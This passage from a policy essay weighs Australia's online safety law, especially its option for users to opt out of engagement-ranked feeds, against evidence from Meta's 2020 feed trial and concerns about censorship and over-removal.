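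The order matters because the chronological Facebook feed in Meta's 2020 trial was less uncivil but contained more political and untrustworthy content. The 69% rise in untrustworthy content would take it only from about 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, and Facebook's emergency measures probably inflated the increase. Australians who opt out may still get a more civil feed with somewhat more untrustworthy content. The drafters could avoid some of that increase by forbidding platforms to order followed accounts' posts by predicted engagement, while still letting them rank spam and unreliable sources lower.

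The 2020 trial is only a partial guide, because friends' posts now take up so little of people's time on apps like Instagram. A feed of followed accounts would remove a lot of what people see there, and many might switch back within days. Platforms have long said that users claim to prefer such feeds but then use them less. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, asks whether less use would be such a bad thing. People who opt out will also keep every account that recommendations led them to follow.

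Australia's duty is narrower than the EU's in one respect. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) argued that the draft was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or freedom of expression, because it defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct. If so, the feed choice is the main part of the law relevant to political hostility. The government could test how well that choice works by having platforms introduce the notification city by city, in random order, over several months. This would also measure effects on people who never opt out.

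### The case for leaving ranking alone

Angus Taylor, Australia's opposition leader, called the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it, according to *Australia passes online safety law* (McGuirk, 2026). The United States also warned that the law would lead to censorship of lawful speech. The economist Sinclair Davidson thinks vague duties will make companies remove too much. *Duty of choice* (First Principles Policy, 2026), an unsigned newsletter, accepts that danger but argues for giving users real control over ranking, and says a choice between two feeds is not enough.

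The worry about over-removal is serious. A company that faces a fine for leaving up a harmful post, but no penalty for deleting a harmless one, will delete too many harmless posts. In the United States, the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's decisions about which posts to show can be protected speech, though it left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The evidence on harm also gives some support for leaving ranking alone. Three months of a chronological feed didn't measurably change Americans' feelings about the other party, and the rankings that did change those feelings moved them by a degree or two. Requiring a new feed therefore probably won't calm national politics.

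The small average effects found in studies weaken the case for telling platforms what to show more than the case for making them test and disclose what they do. A rule that a company must test new ranking weights on past data before launch, keep a record of changes and give researchers access doesn't favour anyone's opinions. The EU's demand that TikTok change the signals it uses is more intrusive and should require stronger evidence, such as a randomised trial of the proposed feed. The studies that found small effects mostly covered American adults and asked about politics, so they are weak evidence about a 16-year-old who watches thousands of sad videos in two weeks, or about a country where the company can't read the posts it recommends.
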